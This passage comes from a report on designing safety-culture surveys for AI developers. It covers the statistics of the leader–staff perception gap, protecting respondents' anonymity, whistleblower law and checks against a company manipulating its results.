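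Model researchers, product engineers, safety evaluators and security staff all count as front-line staff. Researchers shape how a model behaves, and product engineers decide which tools and data it can access. Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability, and security staff can leave a model open to theft. Team managers should form a separate group because hospital supervisors' answers fell between those of senior managers and front-line staff. Lawyers, salespeople and accountants should also receive the survey because they may know about commercial pressure, but their answers should not count toward the front-line score.

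Contractors count as front-line staff if they do the same kinds of work, such as testing models or preparing training data. The survey should also report their results separately, because a combined figure can hide large differences between the groups. At BP's Toledo refinery, 50% of operators but only 6% of contractors gave a problematic answer about blame. Combining equal numbers of each would have given 28%.

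Newcomers present a similar problem. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of FAA staff open only to people who had worked in their part of the agency for at least a year. If an AI developer doubled its workforce in a year and nobody left, that rule would exclude half of its staff. The SAQ's minimum of one month would suit a fast-growing company better, provided that people could mark any question they had not been there long enough to answer. The company could then compare newcomers' answers with those of longer-serving staff, who may have grown used to shortcuts.

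People who left in the past year should answer a shorter questionnaire about their last six months at the company. The main score should exclude their answers because they no longer work there and the angriest may be the most likely to reply. But their answers can show whether critics are leaving. If 10% of current staff had kept a concern to themselves but 40% of leavers had, the lower figure would be less reassuring.

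### Separate results for safety teams

Hospital departments can have similar overall scores but very different problems. In the 54 Chinese hospitals, Zhou and colleagues estimated overall problematic rates from 6.8% to 9.6% across the nine types of department. For psychological safety alone, the estimates ranged from 0.7% in obstetrics and gynaecology to 9.5% in paediatrics.

Safety evaluators are especially important to survey because their findings can stop a release and only they can say whether they had enough time and access to test a model. They are usually a small part of the workforce, so a company should report their results separately. If the groups are large enough, it should also distinguish people who test models from people who research new safety methods, because a researcher who never works on a launch may face much less pressure than an evaluator who has three days to finish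 a week of tests.

Safety teams may give more critical answers than other staff because they see more failed tests and because people who worry about AI are probably more likely to choose safety work. At BP, the full-time health, safety and environment staff were the most critical of funding. They might have been better informed, or had more to gain from a larger budget. Specific questions about missed tests and refused access help because a company can check the answers against its records.

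### Asking leaders to predict the answers

Several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of safety risks. A survey could test part of this complaint by asking leaders to predict what front-line staff will say. Each leader would first answer the questions themselves, then estimate the percentage of staff who will give a problematic response.

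Suppose that at each of two companies, 40% of front-line staff and 10% of leaders expect leaders to ignore a failed safety test before a launch. The perception gap is 30 points at both. Leaders at the first company predicted that 38% of staff would say this, so they know about the distrust but disagree with it, perhaps because they remember launches that they quietly postponed. Leaders at the second predicted 12%. They don't know how common the distrust is, and the distrust is a problem whether or not the staff are right.

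Asking executives to predict staff answers is even more useful for questions about experience. An executive cannot say whether an engineer kept a concern to themselves, and comparing the executive's own experience with the engineer's would show only that they have different jobs. But an executive can estimate how many engineers kept a concern to themselves, and researchers can compare that estimate with what staff report.

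Leaders should make separate predictions for safety teams and other front-line staff, and for each important question. Suppose the true rates on three questions are 10%, 30% and 50%, and a leader predicts 30% for all of them. The leader's average is right, but the leader has not identified where the worst problem is. Leaders should also make their predictions before anyone has seen the results, and without asking their staff, because asking would put pressure on people who had not yet answered.

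A leader who wants to appear modest could predict bad results on every question. Comparing predictions across questions would reveal this, because the leader would overestimate discontent on the subjects where staff were content. None of the three main hospital questionnaires includes predictions from leaders, so they provide no benchmark for how accurate a leader should be.

### Testing the questions before use

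The FAA survey provides a model for choosing questions. Worthington and colleagues began with more than 700 questions from existing surveys, including some from the nuclear industry and NASA, and kept about 300 that matched ten traits of a good safety culture. Independent specialists then rated how well each question measured its trait, which cut the list to 146. Representatives of different parts of the FAA rated whether their colleagues could understand and answer each question, which left 75.

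The representatives in the last step belonged to a network devoted to safety culture, so they may have found its vocabulary easier than their colleagues would. An AI developer should instead hold cognitive interviews with ordinary researchers and engineers, who answer each question aloud and explain what they had in mind. The interviewer might ask what they counted as a "safety concern", or which people they meant by "senior leaders". In Martelaro and colleagues' study, two of the eight participants asked to see the questions beforehand to make sure they had approval to discuss the subject, which suggests that the developer should settle confidentiality before the interviews.

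The questionnaire should start by defining "safety." AHRQ distinguishes patients' safety from that of hospital workers, and *Development, Pilot Study, and Psychometric Analysis of the AHRQ Surveys* (Zebrak, Yount and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate set of questions about hazards to staff, such as lifting patients and facing aggression. A developer could define safety as preventing serious harm from its models, and ask separately about offensive replies or its employees' safety.

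Interviews can also reveal confusing sentences. The Shanghai questionnaire included one statement that the respondent had "never witnessed" a colleague do something unsafe, and another that they had witnessed this in the past year. Everyone who agreed with the second should have disagreed with the first. But 39% agreed with the second and only 29% disagreed with the first, so roughly a tenth of respondents must have given a neutral or contradictory answer. Disagreeing with "never" requires a double negative, which is easy to get wrong in a hurry.

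The next step is a pilot. Worthington and colleagues suggest using about a tenth of the intended respondents to check that the questions are clear and the survey is not too long. At a developer with 2,000 staff and 30 senior leaders, that would mean 200 staff but only three leaders. Former executives, or executives from other technology companies, could take part in the leaders' pilot, so that the company's own leaders are kept for the full survey.

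The pilot will probably show that some questions are unnecessary. AHRQ's developers removed 11 draft statements from SOPS 2.0, partly because some overlapped with others, according to *Listing of pilot survey items dropped from the final HSOPS 2.0*. But a question that fits poorly with the rest may concern a separate problem, as the Shanghai question about shortcuts perhaps did. The company should find out why people answered such a question differently from the others before deleting it.

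Another way to shorten a survey is to give each person only some of the questions. The FAA asked each respondent two randomly chosen questions on each of the ten traits, and the median time to finish was 7.6 minutes. This works for large groups, but there are too few leaders for it to work for them. Only 52 senior managers replied to the FAA, and each answered about 20 of the 75 questions, so the average question received about 14 answers from them. With 30 leaders at an AI developer, the average question would receive eight. Every leader should therefore answer all the questions used to calculate the gap, though front-line staff can each answer a subset.

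The last check is whether leaders and staff understand the questions the same way. Interviewers could show both groups ten short descriptions of events and ask which they would call a safety concern. If nine in ten engineers include a skipped test but only three in ten leaders do, the survey question needs a definition of "safety concern" or some examples. Otherwise, a gap between the groups' answers about reporting concerns could simply mean that they were counting different events.

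Statisticians can also test for differential item functioning. They compare leaders and staff who answered the other questions similarly, and look for a question on which the two groups still differ. With only 30 leaders, the test will miss all but large differences. It also cannot show whether the groups read the question differently or disagree about its subject. If leaders and staff agree about everything except blame, the statement about blame might be ambiguous, or leaders might not know how harshly managers treat mistakes. Asking members of both groups to explain their answers is the better way to find out.

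## How should the gap be calculated?

Calculating the perception gap takes one subtraction, but judging how far to trust the result is harder, mainly because a company has few senior leaders.

Imagine a company with 1,000 front-line staff and 20 senior leaders. It asks them all whether leaders would delay a launch if an important safeguard failed its test. Of the 600 staff who reply, 162 give a problematic response (27%). Of the 18 leaders who reply, 2 do (11%). The gap is

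27.0 − 11.1 = 15.9 percentage points

If one more leader had disagreed, the gap would have been 10.3 points. About 33 staff would have had to change their answers to shift it by the same amount.

### Two margins of error

The usual measure of uncertainty in a percentage is its standard error,

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of problematic responses and n is the number of people who replied. To get the standard error of the gap, add the squares of the two groups' standard errors and take the square root. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

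This formula treats the respondents as samples from very large populations, but 18 leaders are nearly all the leaders the company has. The finite population correction allows for this by multiplying each group's standard error by

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

where N is the size of the whole group.

| | Staff | Leaders | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic responses | 27.0% | 11.1% | 15.9 points | |
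| Standard error, large populations | 1.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 1 to 31 |
| Standard error, corrected for group size | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 11 to 21 |

The narrow interval is right for a question about these 1,020 people at the time of the survey, so a board that wants to know what its present leaders and staff think should use it. If everyone had replied, the uncertainty this interval measures would disappear.

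The wide interval suits questions about the company's lasting tendencies, such as whether its leaders, including those it has yet to appoint, are generally more optimistic than its staff. A regulator comparing two developers would need this interval. It stays wide even if everyone replies, because 20 leaders are still a small sample of the people who might have held those jobs. With a full response and rates of 27% and 10%, the margin would be about 13 points either way.

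Both calculations are rough when only two leaders gave a problematic response. For the wide interval, Newcombe's method, which is more reliable with small numbers, gives about −6 to 25 points instead of 1 to 31. This interval includes zero, so the company shouldn't put much weight on the simpler formula's result, which only just excludes it.

Listing the possibilities is enough to answer the narrow question. Two, three or four of the 20 leaders hold the critical view, depending on the views of the two who did not reply. If four do, and the two failed to reply by chance, the probability that both were critics would be only 3%.

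### What the missing answers could change

Both intervals assume that the people who did not reply would have answered much like those who did. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, show how to find the range of possible figures without that assumption. The lowest possible figure for a group assumes that no nonrespondent saw a problem, so it is the share among respondents multiplied by the response rate. The highest assumes that every nonrespondent saw one, so it is the lowest figure plus the nonresponse rate.

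| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 27% × 0.6 = 16.2% | 16.2% + 40% = 56.2% |
| Leaders | 11.1% × 0.9 = 10% | 10% + 10% = 20% |
| Gap | 16.2 − 20 = −3.8 points | 56.2 − 10 = 46.2 points |

The range for the gap is 50 points wide, which is the staff's nonresponse rate plus the leaders'. A company ten times as large with the same response rates would have the same range. If 90% of staff had replied instead of 60%, and the same share of responses had been problematic, the range would have been about 4 to 24 points.

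Dominitz and Manski apply the idea to a 2024 election poll that reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. The pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters and heard from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. If nothing is known about the voters who did not respond, a candidate's support could lie almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

Such ranges are deliberately pessimistic because they allow for all 400 staff who didn't answer sharing one opinion, which is unlikely. The statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing data but gave them up because they were often too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). But they do show how much of a result comes from the answers and how much from an assumption about the people who gave none.

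In this company, staff could be no more critical than leaders only if both missing leaders would have given a problematic response and no more than 38 of the 400 missing staff would have done so. If either leader replied favourably, the gap would be positive whatever the missing staff said. Getting answers from those two leaders could therefore settle the gap's direction, but its size depends mostly on the missing staff.

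The company can also make a less extreme assumption, such as that the rate among staff who didn't respond is between half and double the 27% among those who did. The rate for all staff is then between 21.6% and 37.8%, and the gap is between about 2 and 28 points, whatever the two missing leaders think. Readers who disagree with that assumption can substitute their own.

Evidence suggests that people who ignore staff surveys are often discontented. In *Employee attitude surveys*, Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues found that, among 194 employees from various organisations, those who would refuse a survey request were less committed to their employer, less satisfied with their supervisors and more inclined to quit. If the same is true of AI developers, the staff figure of 27% is too low. But in the California hospitals, the people who replied only after several reminders were less critical than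 the early respondents, which suggests the opposite. A company therefore can't safely assume that its staff figure is too low or that it is too high.

*Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* explains that the 2017 survey of American federal employees let people opt out once they had given their main reason. A developer could do the same. If most people opted out because they had no time, the missing answers would be less worrying than if most opted out because they did not trust the promise of confidentiality.

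Some people answer the safety questions but leave out their job or team. In *Attitudes of demographic item non-respondents in employee surveys*, Borg found that such people were more likely to feel that employees had too little say. Their answers count in the company's total but not in any team's result, so team results tend to look too favourable. The staff figure could also look too favourable if critics decline to say whether they are staff or leaders. The company should report how many people left the staff-or-leader question blank and how they answered the other questions.

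### How an average can hide an alarmed team

Suppose the 600 staff who replied belong to 20 teams, with 30 respondents in each. In the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, 24 of the 30 give a problematic response (80%). In the other 19 teams together, 138 of 570 do (24%). The company's figure is 27%. It would be 23% if every tester had answered favourably, so the testing team's problematic responses raise the company's figure by only four points.

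For this reason, Sexton and colleagues recommend reading an organisation's results unit by unit. They say attitudes generally vary more between the fleets and departments of one airline than between airlines. *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU* covered 44 neonatal units, where the share of positive responses ranged from 33% to 95%. Response rates ranged from 22% to 100%, although the overall rate was a respectable 63%. Company-wide averages and response rates can therefore hide a team that is alarmed or one where few people responded.

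Two statistics describe how far people within a team agree and how much teams differ. The index r_wg measures agreement within one group on one question:

r_wg = 1 − S² / σ²

Here S² is the variance of the group's answers, and σ² is the variance expected if people chose at random among the options. With A options, σ² is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. A value of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers are as scattered as random ones.

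If nine people in a team of ten disagree with a statement and one is neutral, S² is 0.1 and r_wg is 0.95. The team agrees almost perfectly that there is a problem, so a high value is not necessarily good news. If five people strongly disagree and five strongly agree, S² is 4.44 and r_wg is −1.22. Some researchers reset negative values to zero, but *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) warns that this discards information, because a negative value can indicate opposing camps.

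*Joint problem-solving orientation, mutual value recognition, and performance in fluid teamwork environments* gives the usual interpretation, in which values from 0.51 to 0.70 show moderate agreement and values from 0.71 to 0.90 show strong agreement. In *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, a study of teams in high-risk work, agreement about safety climate ranged from 0.19 to 0.92, and 39% of teams fell short of strong agreement, with values below 0.70.

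The intraclass correlation, often written ICC(1), covers all the teams at once:

ICC(1) = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that goes with team membership. At 0, knowing someone's team does not help predict their answer, and at 1 it predicts the answer exactly. Values usually lie between 0.05 and 0.20, according to *The role of collective affective commitment in the relationship between work–family conflict and emotional exhaustion among nurses*, which found 0.15 for nurses' commitment to their wards.

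In the invented company, 80% of the people who test for dangerous abilities expect leaders to ignore a failed test. If the other 19 teams all have the same lower rate, the intraclass correlation is only about 0.075, which is unremarkable. The statistic averages over all 20 teams, so one extreme team has little effect on it. The company also has to look at each team's result, except where a team is too small to report without exposing individuals.

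### What a difference leaves out

A company where 5% of leaders and 20% of staff report a safety problem has a gap of 15 points, and so does a company where 40% of leaders and 55% of staff report one. At the first company, most people in both groups report no problem. At the second, more than half of the staff and many leaders report one, so better communication between the two groups would leave most of the problem unsolved.

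Dividing the staff rate by the leader rate distinguishes these two companies, since staff report problems 4 times as often as leaders at the first and 1.4 times as often at the second. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* gives both the difference and the ratio. But a ratio, like a difference, doesn't show how high the rates are, because 10% for leaders and 40% for staff would also give a ratio of 4.

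Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, reviews the problems that such subtraction has caused in research on organisations. One is that a difference is usually measured less reliably than the two scores that go into it. If two scores are equally spread, each has a reliability of 0.8, and they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the reliability of their difference is

(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

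This happens because subtraction removes what the two scores share but keeps the random error in both.

A difference between two scores can also seem to explain an outcome when only one of the scores does. Researchers used to subtract what employees had expected of a job from what they experienced, and found that the result was related to satisfaction. They took this as evidence that met expectations make people happy. Later studies that kept the two measures separate found that satisfaction depended on experience, regardless of expectations. The perception gap carries the same risk because it is calculated partly from the front-line score.

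Asking people to judge the gap themselves doesn't solve the problem. Edwards reanalysed a study in which people rated 13 features of a job on how much they had, how much they wanted, and how far the two differed. If people had subtracted one from the other, their first two ratings should have explained nearly all the variation in the third, but for the typical feature they explained 28%. So a question such as "How out of touch are our leaders?" would probably measure something other than the gap.

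The usual alternative is polynomial regression, which keeps both scores and lets the data show how they combine:

Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y² + e

X could be the leaders' rate of problematic responses, Y the staff's rate, and Z an outcome such as the number of serious incidents. The error term e is the part of Z that the scores do not explain. Using the simple gap Y − X means assuming that b₁ and b₂ are equal and opposite and that b₃, b₄ and b₅ are zero. Polynomial regression tests those assumptions. For example, if only the staff's rate mattered, the coefficient of every term containing X would be close to zero.

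The method needs many leaders, each paired with a group of staff, and an outcome for each pair. *Manager–Team (Dis)agreement on Stress-Preventive Behaviours* used 36 teams, and *Digital Stress-Preventive Management Competencies* used 50 managers and 218 of their workers. Even these samples are modest for estimating six coefficients.

One company has one overall rate for leaders and one for staff, which together give one point on the graph. It could match each leader with that leader's own division, but the invented company would then have at most 18 points. Each value of X would be one person's answer, and some leaders, such as a head of finance, might have no front-line staff. Six coefficients can fit almost any six points perfectly, so a close fit to 18 would mean little. Pooling data from the handful of frontier developers would help only if they used the same questions and counted incidents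 in the same way. Until then, a developer should show both rates beside the gap.

### Whether the question works alike in both groups

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's makes sense only if the question works alike in both, a property that statisticians call measurement invariance. A simple model of an answer is

answer = starting point + strength × underlying view

The starting point, or intercept, is the answer expected from someone with an average view. The strength, or loading, shows how closely answers follow a person's view. Suppose a leader and an engineer have the same opinion of the company's safeguards, but leaders habitually avoid the lower half of the scale. If the leader answers 4 and the engineer answers 3, the survey records a gap even though they agree. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* describes this bias, in which a norm specific to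 one group raises or lowers its ratings.

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* sets out the steps researchers use to test for invariance. They first check that the same questions belong together in both groups (configural invariance). They then force the loadings to be equal (metric invariance), and then the intercepts too (scalar invariance), checking each time whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. A fair comparison of averages requires all three kinds of invariance.

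*The Lithuanian version of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT-LT)* reports such a test for managers and other employees. The model fitted almost as well after the researchers forced the loadings and intercepts to be equal across the two groups, so their burnout scores were comparable. That is encouraging, but managers have less reason to give flattering answers about their exhaustion than about their commitment to safety.

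In hospital surveys, leaders and staff can end up answering different questions. Hammer, Ernstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Psychometric properties of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture for hospital management*, adapted AHRQ's questionnaire for the medical directors of German hospitals. When asked about fear of asking questions, a nurse answering the original judges the staff of one unit, while a director judged "staff within units" across the hospital. The 547 directors' answers fitted the questionnaire's 12 dimensions acceptably, although several dimensions were hard to tell apart. That fit doesn't show that a director's score means the same thing as a nurse's.

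The invented company has answers from only 18 leaders, too few to run such a test, but it can calculate how much misreading would explain its result. If 5 of the 18 leaders had given a problematic response instead of 2, their rate would have been 28% and there would have been no gap. The whole gap could therefore come from just three leaders choosing a milder answer than an engineer with the same opinion would have chosen.

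### What to report

The company should publish each group's rate next to the gap, along with the number of people behind each rate, the uncertainty, and each group's response rate. A Swiss hospital study, *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, went further by reporting averages, r_wg, problematic responses and charts of the full range of answers. It treated more than 10% problematic responses as a sign that the safety climate was less than optimal. Both groups in the invented company exceed that threshold, with leaders at 11% and staff at 27%.

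The table adds a second year, in which 12 fewer members of staff and one more leader give a problematic response.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: problematic responses | 27% (162 of 600) | 25% (150 of 600) |
| Leaders: problematic responses | 11% (2 of 18) | 17% (3 of 18) |
| Gap | 16 points | 8 points |
| 95% interval, these leaders and staff | 11 to 21 | 2 to 14 |
| 95% interval, large populations | 1 to 31 | −9 to 26 |
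| Range if missing answers could go either way | −4 to 46 | −10 to 40 |
| Response rate, staff and leaders | 60% and 90% | 60% and 90% |

The gap halved, but reporting only that would be misleading, because most of the fall comes from a single leader, who may have become better informed or may have replaced a colleague who left. The staff's rate fell by two points, which is within the margin of error even after the correction for group size. Two surveys are too few to show whether this company is improving. The trend will become clearer over several years if the survey's wording stays the same and the response rates stay close to 60% and 90%, because a change in who replies can move the gap even when nobody has changed their mind.

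## How can staff answer safely and outsiders trust the result?

Staff at an AI developer will answer a safety survey candidly only if they believe nobody at the company can trace a critical answer to them. Outsiders will trust the result only if the company could not have shaped or hidden it. These aims conflict because details that help outsiders check the result can also help managers work out who gave which answer.

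### What a candid answer could cost

Employees of AI developers can lose a lot of money if they are dismissed. The companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages over several years. Someone with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would lose $3 million if the company dismissed them after one. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can usually dismiss them without giving a reason.

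The Information reported that OpenAI used to make departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, to keep even their vested shares (shares they already owned). OpenAI dropped the policy after it drew criticism in May 2024.

Speaking up can also damage a person's career. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% had worse career prospects afterwards. These figures overstate the danger of filling in a questionnaire, because whistleblowers make specific accusations and the sample contains only famous cases. AI staff may fear something milder, as did an insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, who expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect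 consequences" instead of dismissal. These could include a poor appraisal or a bad word to a future employer, and it would be hard to prove that either was retaliation.

An honest answer could also break a confidentiality agreement, for example if an engineer tells an outside survey firm that a safeguard failed on an unreleased model. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may have made staff more nervous about such disclosures. OpenAI denies that it punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal a month ago can now lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

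A company that wants candid answers should state in writing, before the survey opens, that answering does not breach any agreement. It should also list the few things respondents must leave out, such as passwords and technical details of a model's design.

### How a survey without names can identify someone

Removing names from a survey does not make it anonymous. In this invented company of 2,000 people, three ordinary background questions are enough to identify one engineer.

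| What the survey file records | People who match |
|---|---|
| No background questions | 2,000 |
| Works in model testing | 40 |
| Works in model testing, joined in the past year | 9 |
| Works in model testing, joined in the past year, is a security engineer | 1 |

Anyone with the file and a staff directory could work out which answers were that engineer's. The company might have promised anonymity sincerely, without noticing that the three questions together identified the engineer.

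A confidential survey keeps a link between people and their answers, so it can show whether those who later left were more critical than those who stayed. But that link could leak, or a court could order someone to hand it over. An anonymous survey has no such link, though this makes it harder to stop people from answering twice. For a first survey at a developer where trust is low, anonymity is probably the better choice.

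### Protections and their price

An outside administrator can collect the answers and give the company only grouped results. The contract should forbid the administrator from sharing individual answers, even if the chief executive asks for them. The administrator can send each employee a single-use link and record that someone used it, without storing the link with the answers. Staff should also be able to reply from their own phones, since an employer may monitor work laptops. AIWI gives similar advice to people who take its survey.

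Outside assessors know less about the work and may misread an unusual answer. Staff must also trust a firm that their employer pays. The Canada Energy Regulator advises that outside assessors may get more honest answers where trust is low, but that staff in a tight-knit organisation may not want to open up to a stranger.

Small-group suppression means withholding results for groups so small that a reader could guess individual answers. Minimums of five or ten respondents are common. The state health agency in New South Wales uses eight, and the panel that surveyed BP's refineries used 15. A higher minimum protects respondents better but hides the results of more teams. At an AI developer, a six-person team that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon might never get its own results.

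A threshold also fails if readers can find the withheld result by subtraction. Suppose 14 of a division's 46 respondents give a problematic response, including 9 of the 40 on its larger team. If the company publishes both figures and withholds the result for the other six people, anyone can work out that five of them gave a problematic response. To prevent this, the administrator has to withhold a second figure.

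Team results can also reveal individual answers when everyone agrees. If all 12 members of a team say they are afraid to speak up, their manager knows how each of them answered. The administrator could report "more than 80%" instead, which protects them slightly because any one of them might have answered differently.

Broad answer options make respondents harder to identify. The survey might offer "safety and security" instead of six job titles, and "less than a year" or "a year or more" instead of a start date. But with the job titles combined, the company could not tell whether the people who test models are more worried than those who research new safety methods.

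Written comments are the answers most likely to identify the people who wrote them. A colleague may recognise an event or a turn of phrase, and a language model could compare a comment with years of internal messages to work out who wrote it. The administrator should paraphrase comments before passing them on. "My director told me on Tuesday to drop the failed containment test" might become "A manager discouraged someone from pursuing a failed test". This makes the author safer, but an investigator can no longer tell which day, test or director the comment referred to. The administrator and the company should agree beforehand what to do if a comment describes an immediate danger, and explain this to respondents before they write anything.

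### Asking indirectly

A list experiment can protect respondents even from the people who run the survey. Researchers divide staff at random into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams this year" and "I cycle to work". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "In the past six months, I kept a safety concern to myself because I feared the consequences".

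Suppose 300 people in each group reply. The numbers from the group with four statements add up to 630, an average of 2.1. Those from the group with five add up to 720, an average of 2.4. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the groups should be alike on the harmless statements, apart from chance. The difference estimates the share for whom the sensitive statement is true:

2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or 30%

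Nobody can tell whether someone who answered "3" has a concern. An answer of "5" would reveal one because it means every statement applies, so researchers choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to one person.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the numbers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Asking all 600 people directly would give a margin of less than 4 points, if they answered truthfully. The list experiment would need about 19 times as many respondents to match that. With 20 senior leaders, ten in each group, the margin would be almost 90 points, so the method cannot measure a gap between leaders and staff.

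A list experiment is useful for checking whether front-line staff trust the survey. If 15% admit to hiding a concern when asked directly but the list experiment puts the figure at 30%, some people may be afraid to answer the direct question. With only 600 respondents, though, even a difference this large could be due to chance.

### What whistleblower laws add

Whistleblower laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and most survey answers don't report either. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds products may not qualify. The law doesn't cover contractors, because changes to the bill removed them from the protections, according to a California Legislature analysis.

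SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against these employees for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

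The disclosure must also go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not list outside survey firms. It would probably not cover a tick beside "strongly disagree" either, because a tick contains no information about a specific danger. A detailed comment that reached a suitable manager might qualify.

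If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An anonymous respondent could find it hard to show that their disclosure contributed, because they would have to show that the company knew what they had written.

The European Union's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), covers more people, including contractors' workers, shareholders, former employees and job applicants. It has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission began enforcing the act the same day, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

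The directive protects people who report "information on breaches", which can include reasonable suspicions. "We released the model without a risk assessment that the AI Act requires" would qualify, but "We never have enough time for testing" is a complaint about working conditions. The person must also have used a recognised route, such as the company's internal reporting channel or a public authority, and a staff survey would probably not count as one.

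A company can deal with this by putting a link to a separate reporting form at the end of the survey. The directive allows an outside firm to run a company's reporting channel, so the survey's administrator could run both. Anyone who used the form would be entitled to an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months of that acknowledgement. People who report anonymously keep their legal protection if somebody later identifies them, but each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees, with monthly updates to the person who made the report.

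A survey's administrator should not report to the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team when Transformer examined the company's policy in December 2025, though OpenAI has since updated the policy.

### How a company could shape the result

A company can influence a survey before anyone answers it. It might drop the question it expects to do worst on, leave out contractors, or survey staff the week after cancelling a launch for safety reasons. Managers could tell their teams that a poor score would hurt the company, or lawyers could brief staff beforehand, as some interviewees said happened at Boeing. It can help to ask staff in the survey whether anyone suggested how to respond.

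The company could also run several surveys and publish the best result. Suppose 40% of a large safety division would give a problematic response, and the company surveys 30 randomly chosen members each quarter. If it published only the lowest of the year's four results, that figure would average about 31%, even though every answer was genuine and nobody had become less worried.

The remedy is to settle the terms in advance. Before the survey opens, the company should give an independent auditor:

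- the exact questions and how it will score them;
- the dates, the number of reminders and the list of groups invited;
- the threshold for small groups;
- the results it will release, and when, whatever they are.

The auditor can then compare the published result with the plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar division of power for audits in general, in which auditors can set their own criteria and companies can correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

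A company that keeps its questions fixed may discover that one of them is confusing, but changing it can make results hard to compare across years. ARPANSA's *Safety culture assessments* describes how Australia's radiation safety regulator adopted a broader method for its second assessment of its own staff, in 2023, and could then hardly compare the results with those from 2019. A company can preserve the comparison by giving the old wording to a random half of staff and the new wording to the other half for one year.

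The Australian regulator also published a middling rating of its own culture on four of five topics. Unlike a government agency, a private company has competitors that could exploit such an admission, so it may need a binding commitment to publish unflattering results.

### Why pay should not depend on the score

Tying managers' pay to survey scores would give them a reason to improve the scores in the easiest way. For example, a company might give a bonus to any team in which no more than 20% of answers to a question are problematic. If six people in a team of 25 gave problematic answers (24%), the manager could secure the bonus by persuading one of them to choose "neutral". The manager could also move a critic to another team or suggest that complaints will cost everyone money. Executives would face the same temptation if company-wide safety ratings depended on the scores.

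The hospital studies described here show that climate scores can change easily. AHRQ's draft wording alone raised scores by 17 points, and the number of reminders affected them in California. The studies did not look for deliberate manipulation.

After England set a four-hour target for treating patients in emergency departments, some hospitals manipulated their waiting times by keeping people in ambulances outside, because the clock did not start until they came in. A survey score would be easier to manipulate than a waiting time, since it depends entirely on what people choose to say.

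Medicare's patient safety measure avoids some of this pressure by giving hospitals credit for surveying their staff rather than for scoring well. An AI developer could reward executives for running the survey on the agreed terms. Rewarding a high response rate would be riskier, because managers might press reluctant staff to take part, who might then give only the answers they think are safe.

### Checking the survey against other evidence

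Other evidence can reveal whether a survey has missed something, but each kind has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons and examples behind the answers | The interviewer may steer people, and frightened staff may say less face to face |
| Observation | What people do when a check conflicts with a deadline | People behave differently when somebody is watching |
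| Records of concerns | Whether anyone investigated and replied | Concerns that nobody wrote down are missing |
| Incident reports | Failures that do not depend on staff's opinion of the company | Teams that look harder find and report more |
| Departures | Views that the next survey will not capture | People leave for many reasons |

Records of concerns are especially easy to misread, because an executive may be pleased to see very few. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study does not prove that reporting prevented the fines and lawsuits, but it is a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as a sign of a healthy company.

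Combining methods helps most when they fail in different ways. The Canada Energy Regulator recommends using at least three methods, but surveys, interviews and focus groups all depend on what staff are willing to say. If everyone is afraid, all three could be falsely reassuring. At least one method should use evidence that doesn't depend on staff speaking openly, such as test logs or release schedules.

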